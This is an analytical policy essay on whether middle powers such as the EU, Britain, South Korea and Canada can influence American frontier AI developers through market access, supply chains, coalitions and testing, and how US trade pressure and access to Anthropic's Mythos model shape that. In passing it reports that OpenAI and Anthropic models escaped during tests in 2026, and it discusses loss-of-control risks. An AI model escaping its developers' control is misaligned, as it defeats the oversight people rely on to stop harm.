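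In September 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, said his country had no room to slow down AI development, as Ahn (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow frontier development by adding checkpoints, at which outsiders would test a model each time it reached a new level of ability. Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies supported the general idea. Bae argued that slowing down is quite different for a country that is already ahead than for one trying to catch up. He still wanted brakes that work, and said safety measures should speed up along with the technology.

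Bae's argument is stronger against slowing Korean companies than against testing foreign ones. A threshold of 10^26 operations should mostly apply to American and Chinese developers, so South Korea could enforce its safety duties now with little burden on its own industry. But he also plans a national project to build frontier models. If it succeeds, Korean companies will reach the threshold too, and the ministry responsible for enforcing the duties will have funded their models.

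## Middle-power coalitions and the dispute over leverage

South Korea's maximum fine of about $21,000 is too small to make any frontier developer change a model. Singapore has no binding rules for such companies, and Britain can only ask them for access. Some safety advocates therefore want middle powers to act together. A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth or skill to influence international affairs. Critics reply that these countries would have little leverage even as a group, and that safety organizations should work on something else.

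Leverage is the ability to change someone's decision by controlling something they want or need. It can work without an open threat. For example, an American official might drop a plan because it could disrupt supplies of chipmaking machines, even if no foreign government had mentioned the possibility.

### What middle powers control

| Kind of leverage | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU can fine a developer or take its model off the European market | The developer can leave if a rule costs more than the market is worth |
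| Supply chain | Chipmakers need Dutch machines and Korean memory | A cutoff also hurts the country that imposes it |
| Expertise | British testers find flaws in models before release | The developer can decline the test |
| Legitimacy | Governments publicly endorse or criticize a company's conduct | The company can ignore them |

Market access has had the clearest effect so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's questions. The effect of legitimacy is harder to observe, but it may matter more to a company that needs investors. Anthropic announced plans in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). It might not want several governments to call it reckless just before the sale.

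Supply-chain leverage is potentially the most powerful kind and also the bluntest. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, it would hurt careful and careless developers alike. The chips already in American data centers would keep working, so a cutoff would do nothing about a dangerous model that was about to be released.

### The Dutch chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. If any middle power had leverage over the American AI industry on its own, it should be the Netherlands.

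Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests this against a real negotiation. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China some of its older machines. The sales were valuable, so the Dutch would not have stopped them on the same schedule without American pressure.

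The Dutch seem to have bargained well at first. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment makers' exports to China, a step that an American official called a "down payment" on an agreement with allies. The Dutch introduced their controls in June 2023 but let ASML keep shipping some machines for several months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

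The Dutch had won little. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked export licenses soon after the United States learned how many machines ASML was shipping. In October 2023, the United States extended its rules to some less advanced Dutch machines, and the Dutch matched those rules in September 2024.

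The Commerce Department could have imposed stronger controls on foreign goods made with American technology from the start. Former US officials told Dylan that they held back mainly to protect relations with allies, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML makes its most advanced machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its San Diego subsidiary builds their light source, so the Dutch could hardly have used ASML against the United States without ruining the company.

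Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, would lose more from a cutoff than the middle power would, and could not force it to back down by retaliating. ASML is almost impossible to replace, but the Netherlands does not meet the other two conditions.

The case is only indirect evidence about safety, because the Dutch were resisting an American request and never offered to keep supplying machines in return for, say, a law on testing AI models. But a government that could barely delay a request about its own company would probably have even more trouble making demands about another country's companies.

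In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj concedes that ASML alone achieved almost nothing and proposes a coalition that would bargain with everything its members control, including Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have lost far less than if they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their own frontier model.

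Recent history gives some reason to expect that a middle-power coalition would break up. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* points out that most US allies stayed silent when the Trump administration put 50% tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president. A joint threat to withhold supplies gives little leverage if Washington expects South Korea to make a separate deal.

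The coalition that guywj proposes would also bargain for access to American models, and this aim competes with safety. A country that uses its leverage to get the next Mythos sooner has less left for demanding that Anthropic test it longer. Forethought, a research organization, suggests pursuing access first and demanding a slowdown later, if the United States appears to be heading for total dominance. Its plan includes being ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far outside what politicians would consider today.

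### Plans for a coalition

Official plans are much milder. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She said many governments wanted to learn from the institute that had just tested Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain was thus mainly offering expertise. Kendall also said nobody should see the plan as weakening the country's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

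In June, four days after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from Fable and Mythos, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. Some proposed a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China, that Canada might lead. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported the meeting without naming most of the speakers. One adviser said that if Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen," and saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said that worried staff at the leading developers wanted middle powers to step in.

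In a speech at Davos earlier that year, Carney had called on middle powers to work together. But in the same week as the Ottawa meeting, he reportedly agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed. Canada's government was evidently less committed to independence from Washington than some of the people at the Ottawa meeting.

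On November 9, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The signatories also mention loss of control, which the New Delhi declaration had avoided.

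Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. These promises are more specific than those from most summits, and the companies made them without the US government. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration. Britain and Germany were not among the first signatories either, so Kendall's four countries have not yet become a group.

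The companies also promised to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize. For OpenAI, the relevant authority might well be American. If so, this part of the Paris Call would complement US federal action but could not replace it.

ControlAI and Conjecture, a London AI company, have proposed a far more demanding plan for a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. It would start without the United States or China. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the agreement, and jointly impose heavier penalties on any country that continued dangerous research. These penalties could go as far as economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defense. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow until the superpowers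 preferred to join.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together easily meet the economic threshold but have less than 10% of the world's population. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, and India has shown more interest in attracting AI investment than in restricting AI. The six governments behind the Paris Call represent roughly 7% of world output and less than 2% of its population, and they have not agreed to anything like this.

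Timing is another problem. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two years away and would win them lasting dominance, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt, which avoids the need to coerce them. That plan would be easier to enforce, but it depends on the two governments that have been least willing to stop.

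### Whether outside pressure works

The best-known critic of such plans is Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he objected to the whole idea of using other countries to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He counted EU regulation as part of this effort, because a company that must change how it trains a model to sell it in Europe is in effect subject to European rules on development.

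Leicht thought the safety chapter of the EU code was well designed but doubted that the Commission could enforce anything truly burdensome, since a developer could ask the US government for help. He also argued that rules of this kind work best when officials negotiate them quietly, before politicians take notice, but by 2026 AI and foreign regulation of American companies were both prominent political issues. He thought even less of appeals to the UN, which he said has no real power over an issue if a major power objects.

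The strongest counterevidence is that the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026 as planned, and the AI Office sent its first requests within weeks. Public attention seems to have helped. After that summer's escapes, the Commission began to talk openly about recalling models, whereas quiet diplomacy would have been easier to postpone.

Leicht also doubted that the EU code gave regulators much more information than California's SB 53. The Hugging Face hack suggests otherwise, since OpenAI reported it to the EU under the AI Act, while California's disclosure rules did not cover it.

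None of this refutes Leicht's main prediction, because answering questions requires little of a developer. The Commission has not yet ordered a company to make an expensive change or withdraw a model. If a developer obeyed such an order over Washington's objections, Leicht would be wrong on his most important point. Britain's experience fits his argument better, since Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to British testers while similar American organizations had access.

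The EU is also a poor guide to what other middle powers can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, were legally binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18, while ten of the 20 jurisdictions had none. Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

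Bills drafted in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are more encouraging for supporters of a coalition. Each would impose binding duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting, though none had passed when Schwab and colleagues compiled their data. A coalition that invited only rich allies would leave out some of the governments most interested in regulating developers.

### The effect on safety advocates

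Leicht believes these efforts also do damage. In the United States, opponents can accuse safety advocates of importing European rules, and they have more reason to do so when organizations publicly describe foreign laws as a way to constrain American companies. He considers the ControlAI and Conjecture paper honest about what such a strategy would require, but thinks Americans would be right to find it offensive if it became well known.

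There is some evidence for the accusation he describes. When Vance spoke in Paris, the R Street Institute praised him for rejecting European-style regulation. But the label has not kept safety bills out of Congress. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sponsors a bill that is stricter about releases than the EU code. Ted Cruz's reported objections to the Schatz-Warner bill were about federal power and state laws, not Europe.

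ControlAI is the organization most likely to have suffered the damage Leicht predicted, because it helped write the paper and also lobbies in Washington. By its own count, it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. That count shows that many offices were still willing to meet its staff, but not what they thought of its plans abroad.

Leicht says safety advocates lose influence at home by asking their governments to use scarce bargaining power on behalf of the world. They have also hesitated to support European data centers and frontier models because these might create another competitor in the AI race. A finance minister who wants growth may then stop listening to them on other subjects.

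Oladimeji, writing from Nigeria, replied that national interest and global safety cannot be separated in this way, because a Nigerian policymaker who understands how AI systems can fail is better able to protect Nigerians and has more to contribute to international talks. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI goes further in Persuasion (2026), arguing that countries must ban superintelligence to stay in control. If he is right, a ban serves every country's national interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause would be against a state's self-interest.

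Leicht anticipated this answer and said nobody had made much progress in persuading governments of it. The Paris Call is modest evidence against him, because France and Canada signed this safety declaration alongside their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere. But those governments give up very little by signing it. They would face the conflict he describes only if a rule slowed their own companies or led to a quarrel with Washington.

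### Resilience or a say over development

Leicht wants safety organizations to help middle powers live with AI they do not control. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to build defenses. If AI takes over much of the work in a country without a frontier developer, the profits may go to American companies that its government cannot tax. Countries that feel threatened may also start conflicts or cut off supplies. He argues that safety organizations understand these problems unusually well but lack the people and money to work on them while also trying to regulate American developers.

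This advice looked better after Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in software used in every country. A hospital in Lyon can repair its systems whether or not Congress passes a law, but it may need the best models to find the flaws first. Anthropic chose who got Mythos, and the 12 original partners were mainly American technology companies and banks.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), two writers based in Sweden, reply in *Access is Not Safety* that access to a model gives a country no say over how its developer trains, tests or controls it. Europe's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos on June 2 and lost it ten days later. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped during tests. Better defenses in Sweden would limit the damage from such an escape, but the developer makes the decisions that could prevent one.

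Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers build frontier models together, so that members could decide how cautious to be. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) made a similar proposal, and its 29 authors include Hatz and Yoshua Bengio. Data centers in several countries could share one training run, but nobody has demonstrated the newest methods for this at the scale of the largest models. Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' computing capacity for AI.

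Leicht has since estimated that a joint frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said rich democracies could afford it but probably would not try. The project would need about three million advanced chips, mostly from an American company, and each member would have reasons to abandon it for a deal with Washington. He would rather countries build data centers for American developers in return for the same commercial access that US customers get.

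Even a successful joint project would give its members control only over their own model. Sweden could insist on careful training there and still have no say over OpenAI's next release. The partnership might set a good example or train safety specialists, but it might also pressure American developers to move faster. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not be safer by default.

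Schwab and colleagues object to Leicht's advice on different grounds. They found that most middle powers already regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, so they think these governments have made the change he recommends. Financial regulators have been particularly productive because they already supervise banks and have procedures for reporting trouble. But a duty to report fraud applies only after fraud occurs, and a dangerous model may not cause any. Caio Machado, a co-author, works for The Future Society, which campaigns for stronger EU enforcement, though the paper's figures come from the texts of the laws and policies.

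This only partly answers Leicht, who asked more for cyber defenses and economic strategy than for rules on banks and hospitals. But it weakens the idea that middle powers are neglecting the uses of AI because safety advocates have distracted them with frontier models.

The best way for an organization to divide its staff depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a campaign for binding rules has a 5% chance of cutting a risk by 10%, and a resilience project has a 50% chance of cutting it by 1%. Both cut the risk by 0.5% on average. An organization that thinks the US government will defeat the rules should choose resilience. One that fears a loss of control more than a cyberattack may still prefer the campaign, since better defenses might do little against a system that nobody can shut down.

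### Capacity, choice and deployment

Other writers are less concerned with safety than with keeping middle powers from depending on American or Chinese technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends pooling effort where it matters most, such as AI for power grids, hospitals and factories, while continuing to buy American models and chips. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies revenue. The article advises against using Europe's and Asia's positions in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid.

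Siyi Liu of Cambridge prefers small coalitions in which each country supplies something the others need (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Her example is optical components for AI chips, where French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts. She hopes to spread leverage so evenly that no country can easily coerce another. To show the risk of using leverage, she cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. A threat to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips could similarly persuade the United States to invest in replacements.

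RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* puts speed of adoption first, arguing that for most purposes a country gains more from using a good model widely than from having the best one. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada to achieve that wide use. In *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), Leicht himself takes a similar view of the economic opportunity. The RUSI proposal also includes joint testing, shared standards and joint purchasing, so it leaves more room for safety than the paper's title suggests.

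Joint purchasing could give these countries some influence without a new law. If Britain and Canada bought AI for their hospitals together, they could refuse any model whose developer would not share its test results. Losing a contract is usually less serious for a developer than losing a market, but the governments would not need to prove that the developer had broken a rule. They would still have no influence over a model that the developer kept for its own engineers.

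These strategies also require money that governments have not committed. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the EU offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centers. A coalition that spent this little would probably remain a large customer of American developers, with whatever bargaining power that brings.

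Canada is trying to combine domestic AI capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues instead of passing a comprehensive AI law. David Lametti, its ambassador to the UN, explained this choice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). As a result, Canada has promised to help develop common standards for frontier models but has no general AI law through which to enforce them.

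## US pressure on allies and their dependence on American models

In the summer of 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital companies hours before it was due to take effect. Trump had suspended trade talks over the tax, which he called "egregious." CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump Vows Export Curbs, Tariffs in Digital Tax Reprisal* noted that Britain kept its own 2% levy on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. These taxes are unrelated to AI safety, but Canada's retreat is a warning for anyone who wants allies to regulate frontier developers in place of the US government, because allies can do so only if the US government lets them.

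Washington can interfere with an ally's rule by threatening a penalty, imposing one, or offering something in trade talks that the ally wants more than the rule. Threats are the most common method. They are also the hardest to interpret, because Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others, as TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes.

### What the United States objected to

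The main American steps against European and British digital rules since February 2025 were these:

| Date | US step | Target | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Presidential memorandum ordering a review of foreign rules | Digital taxes, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, and EU and UK policies on speech | Threat |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | The code of practice for AI models | Diplomacy |
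| August 2025 | Warning of tariffs and export restrictions | Digital taxes and platform laws | Threat |
| September 2025 | Warning of a trade investigation after a fine on Google | EU competition law | Threat |
| December 2025 | List of European companies that could face fees or restrictions | EU rules on digital commerce | Threat |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Digital Services Act | Sanction |
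| June 2026 | Warning of a 100% tariff | Digital taxes | Threat |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a trade investigation after another fine on Google | Digital Markets Act | Threat |
| October 2026 | Reported refusal to lower tariffs on steel and other goods | Digital Markets Act | Trade talks |

Only the letter of April 2025 was about AI models. The memorandum named the two platform laws, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026), and also addressed whether EU or British policies encourage censorship, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). Trump's warning that August raised the same issues, Butler (2025) reported in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*. AI came up indirectly in December, when the US trade office's list of possible targets included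 Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

The angriest American reactions to EU technology laws have come after fines, and no American company has yet been fined under the AI Act, so it is too early to tell whether Washington minds it less than the platform laws. In early December 2025, the EU fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and the visa bans followed later that month. On July 23, 2026, the EU fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the Digital Markets Act. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire," in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Trump announced his investigation a day later.

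Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion the year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), so that fine was only about a quarter of 1% of its revenue. The maximum fine under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of revenue, about twelve times as much. If the US government reacts to the size of a fine, it has not yet had reason to show how it would respond to a large one under the AI Act.

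### Visa bans and tariffs

DW reported that the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner whom a US official called the "mastermind" of the Digital Services Act, and on people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, including the British head of a US-based organization. The official reason was that they had pressed American companies to censor speech (Nolan, 2025, *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S*).

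The bans did not stop the EU from enforcing the law, but they applied to private campaigners as well as a politician. HateAid, one of the campaigners' groups, had an official role in reporting illegal content to platforms. AI safety organizations that press the AI Office to punish American developers do comparable work, and some, such as the Future of Life Institute, also need to send people to Washington.

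Tariffs are harder to classify. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs in February 2026, and he has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" foreign practices after an investigation. His officials have used it against the EU twice, but not over digital rules. In July they imposed duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, for doing too little to keep out goods made with forced labor. In November they proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with public comments due by January 5, 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). That proposal is based on findings about excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

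The US can use tariffs it imposed for other reasons to press allies on technology regulation. In October, Politico reported that the US would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (quoted in a post by Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner). The administration could add the AI Act to that demand.

European officials take this pressure seriously because of the sums involved. The EU sells the United States goods worth roughly €500 billion a year, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to about €5 billion. That is more than eight times the largest fine the Commission could impose on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. American importers would pay part of the tariff, but European carmakers would lose sales and complain to their own governments, which have little to gain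 themselves from better-tested chatbots.

TTNews reported that a new Section 301 investigation into the fines would take months, and two small businesses sued within a day over the forced-labor tariffs. Some Americans want to use Section 301 anyway. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) sets out how an investigation of the Digital Markets Act could work if talks failed.

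### The delayed Google fine

The best evidence that trade talks can influence European enforcement comes from September 2025. The Commission was about to fine Google for favoring its own advertising services when its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, intervened. An official told Energy Daily that he had "hit the red button." At the time, the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its car tariffs, as it had promised in a trade deal that July. The head of Germany's Monopolies Commission said that protecting competition "must not become a pawn of the Trump administration," according to Insurance Journal (2025).

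The delay lasted only days. The Commission imposed the fine that same week, and Trump threatened an investigation, as The Hill reported. Trade worries therefore affected the timing, but there is no sign that they saved Google from the penalty. Still, a delay of a few days matters more for AI than for advertising. A commissioner who could hold up a decision on Google could presumably also hold up an order to withdraw a dangerous model, which might do its damage within the week.

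The trade deal left the question of AI open. In their joint statement, PYMNTS reported, the two sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" without naming any law. The Commission then said that changes to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act had not been under negotiation. It did not say the same of the AI Act, perhaps only because the Americans had not asked. Greer took the deal to mean that Europe would not discriminate against American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Most frontier developers are American, so he could describe almost any strict enforcement of the AI Act as discrimination.

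### The letter about the code of practice

American diplomats sent a letter about the code of practice while experts were still drafting the code. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported for Bloomberg that the diplomats argued against adopting the code as it stood and also wrote to several European governments. They called the code "excessively burdensome," according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

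The Commission published the code anyway, ten weeks late. Euronews reported that an official blamed the delay on requests for a longer consultation. The final text no longer included some of what safety researchers wanted, such as firmer protection for whistleblowers, possibly because of the letter.

Another possible explanation is lobbying by the companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that blamed it. The timing also counts against the letter as the main cause, since members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act were already protesting in March about changes to the draft. One of them, Brando Benifei, told Fortune (2025) that there was pressure from the United States, but that it would be naive to try to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough."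 Because the companies and their government wanted much the same thing that spring, outsiders cannot separate their influence. The letter failed in its main aim, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code that their government had opposed.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, is the strongest evidence that Europe has not stood firm. In July 2025 the Commission rejected calls for a pause and said the deadlines were legally fixed, according to TechInformed. Four months later it proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" AI, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices. Ara blamed outside pressure in its headline, *Brussels waters down AI law following pressure from Trump and big business* (2025). EU governments and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, after nine hours of negotiations. Reuters' *EU countries,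 lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported critics' view that Europe was caving in to big technology companies.

The amendments delayed most of the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. They did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

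Washington had some part in this. Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025) reports that an EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. But the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which also bind European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, rather than the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies and were the ones the US Mission had attacked. That choice suggests that pleasing the Americans was not its main aim. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) described the package as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive with the United States and China. In addition, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

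Most likely, European businesses wanted the delay for their own reasons and American pressure made it easier to grant. The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that Washington can get rules on frontier AI softened, but better evidence that the dates in the AI Act can move, since the Commission had ruled out a pause shortly before.

South Korea's grace period is similar. It spares American developers any fines until at least January 2027. Greer told Congress in April 2026 that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). But the South Korean government had already announced the grace period by then, and it had its own industry to protect.

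None of this would reveal cases where a government expected US pressure and so never proposed a rule. Britain promised a law on frontier AI and still doesn't have one. Ministers may have been worried about Washington's reaction, about economic growth, or about neither.

### The next test

European leaders seemed less afraid of Trump by late 2026. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax digital services, PBS reported. Several leaders were nevertheless open to an EU-level tax on those services in November, according to a Politico report relayed by Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

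The Commission may soon have to show how firm it is on AI, because it was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them while Washington is deciding on the 15% tariff. The choice of companies might soften the American reaction. The administration may be slower to defend Anthropic than Google, since it has been fighting Anthropic in court and took two of the company's models offline in June. But it could also object to a foreign government punishing any American developer.

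### Who got Claude Mythos

Allies also depend on American companies for the models themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous to release to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Most of what is known about who got in comes from Chatham House, apart from the date on which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access:

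| Recipient | What it got | When (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks | The model, to secure their systems | April |
| More than 40 unnamed organizations | The model, to secure their systems | By early June |
| US government and its agencies | Access to the model | By early June |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model, for testing | April |
| Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators | A briefing | Reportedly agreed in mid-May |
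| ENISA | Access to the model | June 2 |

Most other governments got no access. Anthropic decided who did, and in April no ally had a legal right to overrule it. The British institute got access early, probably because it had tested the company's models before. The EU had a much larger market and the only binding law, but its enforcement powers under that law had not begun. It had to negotiate for access and waited nearly two months.

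The US government then took over the decision about access. Its export controls of June 12 cut off ENISA after ten days and also cut off the British. An ally that wants the next such model may therefore need consent from both the developer and the US government.

The AI Office's new powers help only in part. They let the Commission demand access to a model to check it, but the AI Act gives no such right to a hospital that needs the model to find security flaws in its own software. If a developer offered a model only to American partners, it could also argue that the model was not on the European market and that the Commission therefore had no right to test it.

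### Caution or capacity

This dependence could make allies timid. A government that hopes to get access to the next model like Mythos has a reason to avoid quarrels with the company that decides who gets it. One possible response, which Chatham House calls alignment, is to offer an American or Chinese developer public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Chatham House doubts that this would guarantee access in a crisis, and Britain's experience in June supports that doubt.

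So far, the Commission seems willing to challenge American AI companies. By early June, OpenAI had decided to give it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, and Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA. The Commission still sent both companies formal questions and spoke publicly of recalling models. It may have held back in ways outsiders cannot see, but a government mainly concerned with keeping its access would probably have been quieter.

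Dependence also gives allies a reason to build their own capabilities. In July, Virkkunen said Europe could not rely only on foreign technology for capabilities critical to its security, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said the Commission and ENISA would write a blueprint for who in Europe gets access to advanced models and on what terms. The Commission would also set up a secure platform by the end of 2026 to test how AI can help defend sectors such as energy and health, and expand its capacity to evaluate models by 2027. She also wanted Europe to develop frontier models, but conceded that public money alone could not pay for them.

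Better testers would make the AI Office less dependent on developers' own reports. But they would still need access to the models, and a blueprint for sharing access is of little use if the developer or the US government refuses it. The larger evaluation capacity is also not due until 2027, months after the first investigations may begin. Until then the AI Office could ask Britain for help, but even the British institute reportedly failed to get Anthropic's next Mythos model before its release in September.
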